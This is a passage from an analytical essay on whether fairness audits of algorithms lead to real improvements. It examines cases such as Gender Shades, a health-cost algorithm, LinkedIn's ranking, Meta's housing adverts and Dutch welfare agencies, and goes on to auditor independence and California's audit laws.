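None of the cases below compares audited organisations with similar unaudited ones before and after the audit, so interpreting each case requires some judgement about what else could have affected the results.

### The companies named in Gender Shades

The best-known case concerns online services that guess whether a face in a photograph is male or female, which software developers pay to use in their own products. In May 2017, Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three of these services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii (Face++). The study used portraits of members of parliament to compare error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three services had their highest error rate for darker-skinned women.

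The companies received the findings in December 2017, and the researchers named them publicly in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the companies' updated services for *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's highest and lowest group error rates.

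| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.5 |

The named companies narrowed their gaps without making more mistakes with other groups. IBM's overall error rate fell from 12.1 to about 4.4 per cent, and the other two companies' rates also fell.

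The Gender Shades audit probably contributed to the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, still had gaps about as wide as the named companies had in 2017. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women, the group the researchers had highlighted, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because these women had the most errors to remove and lighter-skinned men had almost none, so any general improvement would have helped the women most. IBM also released its update only 66 days after receiving the findings, so some of the work may already have been under way.

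The main difficulty in judging the audit's effect is that Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows how much their gaps had changed since 2017. The three named companies narrowed their gaps by 22 points on average. The audit would account for about two of those points if Amazon and Kairos had narrowed their gaps by 20 points over the same period, from a much worse start, and might account for all 22 if their gaps had stayed the same. Kairos is an imperfect comparison in any case, because its chief executive knew about the problem and had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

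The size of the improvement also depends on how one counts errors. Raji and Buolamwini left out photographs in which a service found no face, so a company could in principle lower its error rate by failing to detect faces in difficult pictures. They found that IBM's service had an error rate of 16.97 per cent for darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.46 per cent in its own repeat of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its service was at least 99 per cent confident.

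Amazon also became a named company when Raji and Buolamwini published these results. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, which had never been publicly audited, on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. This time the researchers tested several tasks, including estimating a person's age to within eight years.

| Company | Earlier public audit of gender recognition | Gap in recognising gender | Gap in estimating age |
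|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's gap of 0.5 points is not directly comparable with its 31.4 points from the year before, because the photographs were different. The companies had probably also seen pictures of these celebrities, since their services could name most of them. But Clarifai's service named them correctly 95 per cent of the time and still had a gap of 19.1 points in recognising gender, so the test was not easy enough for every service to pass. Together with the earlier results, this is fairly good evidence that public audits led companies to fix their services' performance on the audited task.

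The age figures suggest that the repair did not extend to age. Raji and colleagues think companies may have an incentive to fix only the disparities that outsiders publicly measure. But nobody had measured the age gaps earlier, so they may also have been narrowing, and age is harder to estimate than gender. Still, an organisation that knows which figure an auditor will check next year has a reason to work on that one. At the retailer, an annual comparison of men and women would put no pressure on anyone to change a flag that treats younger applicants worse.

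Raji and colleagues also doubt that gender recognition was worth improving. It excludes transgender and non-binary people, and even a correct guess can promote stereotypes. Equal error rates on this task are weak evidence of how a shop or police force treats the people in front of its cameras.

### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems use commercial programs to pick out patients who would benefit from extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used program predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the data covered 49,618 patients at one academic hospital,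 6,079 of them Black.

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers simulated this change, which no hospital had made, by replacing the healthiest white patients among the highest scorers with sicker Black patients who had just missed out, until no such swaps remained.

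When Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict cost and another to predict active chronic illnesses, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the first model's highest-risk group and 26.7 per cent of the second's. This is a large change, and it required no adjustment for race. It is smaller, however, than the effect implied by the 46.5 per cent figure, which people often attribute to giving the program a better target. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the figure this way.

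The researchers also worked with the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of a repair, but the test used stored records, before anyone used the new score to offer help to patients.

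It is much less clear whether hospitals ever used a repaired version. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, a review, names the vendor as Optum and states that the company changed the algorithm after the study, but gives no figures for who received help afterwards. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* credits the correction to the researchers and notes their warning that results from one hospital may not apply to others. A vendor can update its product while some customers keep the old version. To find out what happened, somebody would have to return to the hospitals and count how many equally ill Black and white patients now get into the programmes.

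The case also shows the risk of accepting an organisation's target as given. The program predicted cost competently, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs could have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of an important system to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the measured quantity represents the social goal. A decision record like the retailer's would contain most of this information, provided somebody outside the project had the authority to object to the answers.

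### A promise checked at pymetrics

Unlike the companies in Gender Shades, Pymetrics, a hiring vendor whose customers ask applicants to play online games, chose its auditors. In summer 2020 it let a team from Northeastern University test its promise that every model it launched would satisfy the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

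The auditors examined the source code and the working files from seven completed client projects. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios for sex and race as the company had described, and that the models did not use either as an input. A client with biased hiring practices might supply misleading data about its best employees, so the auditors also fed the system manipulated data to try to get a biased model past the checks, but they never succeeded.

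The auditors found that nothing in Pymetrics' software prevented a data scientist from skipping the checks and launching an untested model. Instead, the company required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist to review the work. The auditors considered this reasonable protection and concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit.

The audit carefully tested a narrow claim. By agreement, the auditors did not question the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. They also left out the company's annual checks on real applicants. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid before the company saw the findings so that payment could not depend on a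 good result. The contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not write or alter the results.

Pymetrics's pass does not contradict the later finding by Bommasani and colleagues that 10.6 per cent of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, because they found those disparities in applications the auditors had agreed not to examine. Before launch, Pymetrics tested its models on people who had previously played the games, with equal numbers from each group. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that these people might differ from the applicants for a particular job. They were partly reassured by the company's promise to check models again after launch and replace any that failed, but the audit did not cover that promise.

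Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics gives no evidence about whether auditing makes hiring fairer, because they measured the models only once and found nothing that the company had to change. They also did not check what happened to real applicants, though an employer who read only that pymetrics had passed could easily have believed that someone had.

### LinkedIn's figures and an outside measurement

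LinkedIn has published the strongest experimental evidence that a repair worked. Its software ranks the candidates in a recruiter's search, and recruiters are more likely to contact those near the top. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), written by LinkedIn employees, describes a method that makes each part of the ranking reflect the mix of men and women among the qualified candidates.

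Suppose women make up 40 per cent of the candidates for a search. The method keeps the number of women in the first *k* places at 0.4 × *k*, rounded up or down, so the first ten places contain four women and the first 25 contain ten. The software compares candidates' scores within each sex to decide which woman or man comes next.

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018. It randomly chose half of its recruiters, several hundred thousand people in all taking part, and showed them the adjusted rankings while the rest saw the original ones. The share of searches with representative results was 33 per cent with the original rankings and 95 per cent with the adjusted ones. The company also calculated a measure called skew:

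skew = ln(group's share of the first *k* places / group's share of all candidates)

A skew of zero means that the group has exactly its expected share. For the worse-off sex in the first 100 places, the average skew was −0.259 without the adjustment and −0.011 with it. If these averages are natural logarithms, the group had about 77 per cent of its expected share without the adjustment and 99 per cent with it. They may instead be in base 10, because a worked example in the paper gives the natural logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value. In that case, the shares were about 55 and 97.5 per cent.

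Random assignment removes most of the doubts that apply to Gender Shades. Both groups of recruiters used LinkedIn in the same weeks, so seasonal or job-market changes could not explain the difference. But the experiment measured the effect of a repair that LinkedIn could have made without an audit. It also did not measure who was hired. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and got about as many positive replies, which reassured the company about its business, but the published totals do not show whether more of those messages went to women. After the experiment, LinkedIn extended the method to all recruiters.

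*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) said the company would explore audits by "vetted external expert groups". Behzad, Devic and colleagues carried out the first independent study of LinkedIn's search tool, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), without asking for permission. They bought access to a basic version for recruiters, which costs $170 a month after a free trial. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates.

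LinkedIn does not tell recruiters a candidate's gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. When two of them checked 5,700 profiles by hand, they agreed with the inferred gender 95 per cent of the time. They compared their results with LinkedIn's figures using the 12 searches in which they could see almost every candidate. Women generally had less than their expected share of the top places. In the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 places, the skew for whichever sex was worse off was significantly more negative than LinkedIn's figure of −0.011.

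The benchmark is a little too strict for short lists. If women make up 30 per cent of candidates, an exactly proportional first page of 25 people would need seven and a half women. With eight women, men have slightly less than their share and the skew is −0.029, so even the best possible page falls short of the −0.011 benchmark. Behzad and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the best result each list could achieve, and still found women under-represented at the very top.

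The researchers also measured how many candidates dropped out of the top results on later days, which LinkedIn's published figures do not cover. Recruiters often repeat a search over several days, and a candidate who drops out of the first pages may never hear from them. Among the first 25 and the first 50 candidates, the share of women who had dropped out was about seven percentage points higher than the share of men. The researchers could not tell whether a missing candidate had found a job or moved down the list.

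These results give good reason to doubt that LinkedIn's rankings in 2025 were as balanced as its figures from 2018, but they do not show that fairness declined. Behzad and colleagues ran different searches, saw only people within three steps of their own account's contacts, and had no outside measurement from 2018 to compare with. They think LinkedIn still uses some adjustment, because the disparity faded further down the list. This is weak evidence, since disparity fades in any ranking. By the end of the list, each group's share has to equal its share of all candidates, and many of these lists had fewer than 200 people.

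LinkedIn could answer most of these doubts by repeating its experiment and publishing the result. Behzad and colleagues ask for auditors to have direct access to the search tool, more detail about the ranking method, and permission to create test profiles hidden from real recruiters. Auditors could then change only the name on a test profile and see whether its ranking changed.

### Housing adverts under a court settlement

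No court forced LinkedIn to publish anything or meet a target. Meta, which owns Facebook, had less freedom over its housing adverts. Independent researchers had shown that Facebook delivered adverts unevenly by sex and race even when advertisers did not ask for this. In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertising and settled with the company.

Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advert with everyone who was eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 38 per cent of those who have seen the advert, the difference is 12 percentage points, and the system is designed to show it to more women. The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the covered adverts when measured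 by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, independently reviewed Meta's compliance.

Of the companies here, Meta had the least room to choose a flattering measure after the fact, because the settlement fixed the measure, the threshold and the date. The targets still allowed a good deal of unevenness, since up to 19 per cent of the covered adverts could miss the 10 per cent limit for race without putting Meta in breach. Meeting a target also shows only where delivery ended up. Measuring how much it improved requires the same figure for adverts delivered without the system.

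Errors in the estimates of race could make delivery look more even than it was. Behzad and colleagues mention that, according to Meta's technical report, its method of inferring race is at most 85 per cent accurate. Suppose half of an advert's eligible audience is Black and half is white, but only 38 per cent of the people who see it are Black. If the estimates are wrong for 15 per cent of each group and the errors are not corrected, 41.6 per cent of the viewers will appear to be Black. The measured difference will be 8.4 points instead of 12, and the advert will meet the limit. In a 2025 study of advert delivery, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that such errors cause auditors to miss real disparities, and they proposed a correction.

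The settlement is more likely than the earlier outside audits alone to have caused any improvement, because it obliged Meta to act. But the audits came first and helped make the problem public, so neither should get all the credit. The figures also cover only who sees an advert. Meta can meet its target by delivering an advert evenly within the audience an advertiser chooses, even if that audience includes few Black people, and a landlord can still turn away the people who reply.

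### Two Dutch public agencies

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that Amsterdam had followed recommended practice in building Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose a model whose reasoning people could inspect, sought outside advice and tested for bias before using the program on real applications. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

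In early tests, Amsterdam's program for flagging applications to investigate wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the past cases used in training, and the disparity shrank. The city dropped the program after a 2023 pilot on new applications, in which it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation.

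After the city repaired the disparity it had measured, a second measurement on stored records was reassuring. Only the pilot showed that the repair had not carried over to new applicants. These applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, whom caseworkers had not chosen at random. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot produces few wrong flags in each group. An auditor who had stopped before the pilot would have reported a success. The same caution applies to the 84 per cent improvement in the health-cost algorithm.

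DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used a risk profile for about a decade before outsiders examined it. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the profile helped DUO decide whose address to check. It gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. None of these criteria refers to ethnicity, but together they selected students with a migration background more often.

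Journalists reported in 2023 that students accused of fraud disproportionately had a migration background, and DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, stopped using the profile that selected students for checks. The accounting firm PwC and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, then investigated. Algorithm Audit obtained figures from the national statistics office, which could link the selected students to their migration background without giving DUO anyone's details. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. That November it announced it would set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students, roughly €6,000 each.

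The audits deserve much of the credit for this result. Without the national statistics, the government could have kept arguing about whether a pattern in some lawyers' files was typical. But press coverage had already prompted DUO to suspend the profile, and the childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch politicians unusually sensitive to such accusations. The compensation repairs some of the harm to past students. To measure how fairly DUO selects students for checks now, somebody would have to compare later checks by migration background.

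### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of audit | Organisation | Binding or voluntary | What happened to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Outcome audit by outsiders | Private | Voluntary | Measured improvement on the same photographs, with no proper comparison group |
| Health-cost algorithm | Outcome audit by outsiders | Private vendor | Voluntary | Measured improvement on stored records; wider change only reported |
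| Pymetrics | Audit of code and procedures, by invitation | Private | Voluntary | No change measured |
| LinkedIn | Outcome audits, first internal and then external | Private | Voluntary | Measured improvement in an experiment; less favourable outside figures later |
| Meta | Outcome audit with an outside reviewer | Private | Binding | Delivery measured against fixed targets |
| Amsterdam | Outcome audit in a pilot | Public | Voluntary | Disparity measured again in use; program dropped |
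| DUO | Outcome and process audits by outsiders | Public | Commissioned after press reports | Past disparity measured; compensation announced |

The clearest improvements are in error rates, rankings and advert delivery, which a company's engineers could change centrally. Nobody measured whether more people from the disadvantaged group got a job or a home in any of these cases. LinkedIn probably could have counted the messages women received, and a hospital could count the patients in its programme, so some of the missing figures could be obtained.

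The table also contains almost nothing about the effect of process audits. AstraZeneca's, the fullest public example, did not measure outcomes either. The nearest evidence comes from taxation. Raji and colleagues cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which auditors examined how companies prepared their tax returns as well as the returns themselves, and the companies became more compliant. This offers some support for the idea that inspecting a procedure can change conduct, but a tax office can demand the money a company owes, and fairness auditors often have nothing comparable to demand.

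### Which cases become known

The number of improvements in the table is not a success rate for audits, because somebody had a reason to publish each case. Researchers publish striking disparities, journalists look for scandals, and companies announce repairs that worked. LinkedIn, for example, might have written less about its experiment if the share of representative searches had stayed at 33 per cent.

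*Can AI be Auditable?* notes that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Some of these audits will have led a company to fix a serious problem before launch, which may be the most useful thing an audit can do, but outsiders can almost never observe it. Others will have found a problem that managers then ignored. Nobody knows which is more common, so the published cases could make auditing look either better or worse than it is.

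Companies that invite outside auditors are also unusual. Wilson and colleagues write that their audit succeeded in large part because pymetrics had already documented practices that they could check. A vendor that had no such records, or suspected it would fail, had little reason to invite an audit. Public agencies have less choice about outside scrutiny, since journalists can request their documents and elected politicians have to answer for what the agencies do. That may be one reason the two agencies here look worse than some of the companies.

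A register of audits would help if organisations had to enter each audit before they knew its result, and state which disparity they would measure and when they would measure it again. Researchers could then see how many audits led to an improvement, how many did not and how many never had their results reported.

### When an organisation drops the system

Leaving out withdrawn systems like Smart Check, because they have no second version to measure, omits some of the largest effects an audit can have. It can also make the remaining systems look as if they had improved. Suppose auditors examine ten systems, six with a gap of 5 percentage points between groups and four with a gap of 20. The average gap is 11 points. If the owners withdraw the four worst systems and change nothing else, the average falls to 5, although the remaining six are no fairer than before. The withdrawals are still a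 real result, because people are no longer exposed to the four worst systems.

In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon announced that it would stop selling its product to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until there was a federal law regulating the technology. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades, an audit published more than two years earlier, as evidence in letters about police use of facial recognition. But the companies made their announcements during the protests for racial equality, which probably determined the timing.

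Whether a withdrawal makes treatment fairer depends on what replaces the system. After Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, caseworkers still decided which applications to investigate, and they may have biases of their own. When DUO stopped using its profile, it could select students at random. Random selection treats groups equally, but to find the same number of fraud cases, the agency would have to inspect more students who have done nothing wrong. If the retailer drops its flag, recruiters who still want to avoid early leavers may reject some of the same younger people on a hunch, without leaving a log of scores for the union to examine. The retailer should therefore keep counting interviews by age after it switches the flag off.

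## What makes an organisation act on an audit

If the retailer's auditor reported that stores skipped most of the random interviews and that nobody checked the estimate of two extra staff for phone calls, the directors could file the report and change nothing. Meta worked towards fixed targets because a settlement required it to, but most audits end with a report that nobody has to act on. Whether an organisation acts then depends largely on who else reads the findings and what consequences managers face for ignoring them.

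### How an audit can leave everything as it was

Sceptics say the problem starts when the retailer hires the auditor. The retailer picks the firm and pays the fee, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract to a gentler rival. The two then agree on an audit standard, and because the common definitions of fairness conflict, the retailer can ask the auditor to check precision, which is equal for both age groups, and leave out false positive rates, which differ. If the auditor finds a fault anyway, the retailer has no duty to fix it. It can still put "independently audited" on its website, a practice critics call audit washing, and the union, a journalist or a judge may take the words as evidence that the flag is fair.

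The 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay *Fairness Audits as Theater* calls fairness audits "legitimation theater". It argues that an audit can even reduce scrutiny, because a regulator who sees a report may decide there is nothing left to investigate. The essay relies on examples and does not measure how often this happens. Its argument also fits commissioned audits much better than audits like Gender Shades, whose researchers had no client to please and chose their own measure.

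The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how outsiders come to accept an organisation's policies and procedures as proof that it follows a rule. When Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964, it did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, some of which changed very little. Adopting the visible forms of a rule without changing the conduct it covers is called symbolic compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. Employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. The same could happen with AI audits if judges accept a certificate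 without asking for the selection rates.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described how auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of its work as auditing spread through British public life, and how organisations rearranged themselves to be easy to audit. Power distinguished two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, a compliance department keeps the auditors occupied while the real work goes on as before. In colonisation, staff change their work to suit the audit. The retailer's stores might hold every random interview on the calendar but send each applicant home after five minutes, and an auditor who checked only the calendar would pass them.

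### What an audit can change inside a firm

Defenders of auditing reply that the sceptics overlook people in the firm who already wanted change. The retailer's head of recruitment, for example, argued for phoning flagged applicants and lost. An outsider's finding that nobody had checked the staffing estimate is a good reason to reopen the argument. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the company's principles with their teams. Even a fairness officer hired for show may take the job seriously and ask for a budget.

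If an audit is only a ceremony, the company will spend the money on documentation and keep its launch dates. If the audit has changed the company, some of the money will go to testing and repairs, someone will gain the authority to delay a launch, and meeting minutes will record a manager winning an argument by citing a finding. Researchers could look for these signs in a group of companies that have all agreed to an audit, randomly choosing half to be audited first and using the rest as a comparison group while they wait. The researchers would also have to count which job applicants get interviewed, because a fairness team can spend a larger budget and achieve nothing.

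AI auditing still seems to lack a trial of this kind, so the best causal evidence comes from older forms of inspection.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year trial with the state regulator at 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

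Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. According to the back-checks, 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

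This strongly supports both the sceptics' first complaint and the view that better auditing changes conduct. But the plants had a reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second trial, which the same four researchers ran with the regulator over the same period. They doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They suggest that the extra visits found too few of the extreme polluters whom the regulator was likely to punish.

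Some of this carries over to AI. Repeating a measurement may even be easier, since a second auditor can run the same stored applications through the same version of the program but can't re-measure last month's smoke. The bigger obstacle is that the law limits particulates but not false positive rates, so even an honest report that the retailer wrongly flags 30 per cent of younger stayers would give a regulator nothing to enforce.

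The Gujarat trial also tested several changes together, so a government that adopted central payment without the back-checks could not count on the same result. Random assignment requires enough competent auditors, which Gujarat had for inspecting chimneys but few places have for auditing hiring software.

### What worked in American workplaces

Research on employers is closer to the retailer's problem, although the employers were not randomly assigned to diversity measures. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared the make-up of management before and after each measure. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity had the least effect, while mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came when an employer made somebody responsible for results, for example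 through a committee that set goals and checked progress. After an employer created such a committee, the odds of a manager being a Black woman rose by about 27 per cent, which would take a share of 2 per cent to roughly 2.5 per cent. The odds rose by about 19 per cent for white women and 12 per cent for Black men. Training and mentoring also worked better where somebody had this responsibility.

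Comparing each workplace with its own past removes many differences between employers, but it doesn't account for changes in leaders' priorities. A new chief executive who cares about diversity may both set up a committee and promote more women.

Compliance reviews of federal contractors were the nearest thing to a compulsory fairness audit. Under a 1965 executive order, officials could examine a contractor's hiring and pay records, negotiate changes and, in extreme cases, bar the company from government work. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), Kalev and Dobbin found that these reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits on the number of women and Black people in management. They attributed the difference to reviews changing employers' routines.

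Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, compared workplaces that came under the order at different times. Five years after a workplace came under it, the Black share of its employees had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average. The share kept rising at a similar pace even after a company stopped being a contractor. Miller attributes this partly to employers having found better ways to screen applicants.

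That persistence is the best evidence for the defenders' reply, because firms that were acting only to satisfy an inspector should have stopped when the inspections did. But Miller measured the effect of the whole regime, including written plans and the threat of losing contracts, so a consultant's report without that threat may have much less effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so employers no longer face these reviews for race and sex.

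### Who picks and pays the auditor

An AI regulator could follow Gujarat's example by collecting fees from employers and assigning auditors at random. Without a regulator, the retailer could still make its auditor more independent by letting the union choose one from a shortlist, paying in advance as pymetrics did, and signing a three-year contract so that the auditor would not lose the next two fees over a harsh first report.

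Checking the auditors is a separate problem. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people working in AI auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and some formal evaluation of auditors, possibly accreditation.

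California mainly addressed the last of these in two laws signed on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only auditors on a state register to offer or conduct a "covered" AI audit from January 2029. Auditors may not assess their own work, and firms may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past year. Auditors must describe any gaps in the evidence and keep their records for ten years. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

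These rules would stop auditors from inspecting procedures they wrote for a client. They do much less to prevent financial conflicts of interest, because the client still chooses the auditor and, under the law, reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the client within days of finishing.

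The law also covers less than its title suggests, because it applies only to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. On that wording, the retailer would not need a registered auditor for an audit against its own ethical principles. The audited company receives a report, which must suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, but the company need not publish the report or adopt any of the remedies.

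The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks. No company has to hire one. A company that does may pay market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The July 2026 version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission on AI standards, but the final law does not.

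| | Gujarat trial | New York's Local Law 144 | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The employer or vendor | The audited company |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The employer or vendor | The audited company |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Yes, for a sample | Not routinely | Not routinely |
| Who gets the results | The regulator | The public, in summary | The audited company |
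| What follows a bad result | The regulator can punish the plant | Nothing under this law | Nothing under these laws |

California's laws may well produce more competent auditors. On the evidence from Gujarat, competence was not the main thing missing.

### From a finding to a repair

Back-checks are probably the cheapest feature to add. A regulator could recalculate one audit in ten from the original records, without telling auditors which ones. In New York, the state comptroller rechecked published audits and found many potential violations that the city had missed, so even a crude repeat can be worthwhile.

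Publication puts pressure on a company only if some reader can penalise it. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery, audited their spending and published the results. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent. They attribute most of this to officials' fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties. A retailer has no voters, but if it publishes a bad ratio, the union can raise the figure in the next pay talks.

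Kalev and colleagues' results suggest giving each finding an owner. For the missing interviews, the auditor could write: "28 of about 40 random interviews in September did not take place. Owner: director of human resources. Deadline: 31 January 2028. Closed when the calendar shows one in ten for two months running." A recommendation to "strengthen monitoring" has no owner, and the retailer could claim to have met it by sending an email.

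The re-test should include a check the owner did not prepare for. Amazon's and Microsoft's face services did well on the gender task that researchers had audited but much worse on age. The retailer's auditor could repeat the agreed comparison by age and add an unannounced one by sex, or by age and sex together.

Somebody also needs the authority to keep a system switched off until it passes, and should not report to whoever promised the stores a launch date. But the more an audit can hurt a project, the more its managers gain by calling the project "analytics" and leaving it off the list. An organisation that introduces a veto should therefore do more to find unlisted systems, and should probably limit the veto to the few systems that turn people away.

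### An audit as a defence and as evidence

Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, describe three roles for audits, as part of an industry code, a condition for immunity from lawsuits, or a legal requirement. Of these, immunity would give companies the strongest reason to buy an audit, but they would have the least reason to care what the auditor found after issuing the certificate. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the state's bill originally protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by an AI system that a designated private body had certified. Under the final law, such an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. The change was sensible, because full immunity would have written Edelman's symbolic compliance into law.

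An audit can still help a defendant. An employer sued over unequal effects has to show that its practice is job-related, and a careful audit may contain the proof. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, treat bias testing, or the absence of it, as relevant to a claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and "the response to the results". Under such a rule, an employer that found a disparity and repaired it is better off than one that never tested, but if it found a disparity and did nothing, its opponents can use the audit as evidence that it knew.

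Lawyers can run bias tests themselves and keep the results confidential. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe an example in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Job applicants are suing Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, for discrimination. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it, its purpose was legal advice and Workday had not given it to a regulator. The applicants objected that Workday's "AI Fact Sheet" told people that it tested for bias, but the judge ruled that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

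A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people who say its product harmed them. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to put their bias testing under the direction of lawyers. This serves their clients but makes audits less likely to inform the public. Privilege may not cover everything. PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's analysis, reports that Workday had to produce historical data underlying its bias audits. A legal duty to test and publish would limit the tactic more firmly, because a company cannot easily claim that a report it must post online was confidential legal advice.

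Acting on an audit finding carries a legal risk in the United States. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after learning that no Black candidates would qualify for the vacancies. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have been unlawful. The Court left employers free to consider fairness while they design a test. A separate 1991 provision forbids employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes. Both rules are good reasons to audit before launch, when the retailer can still change the target or the inputs for everyone and has not promised anybody an interview.

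### Mobley v. Workday and the federal retreat

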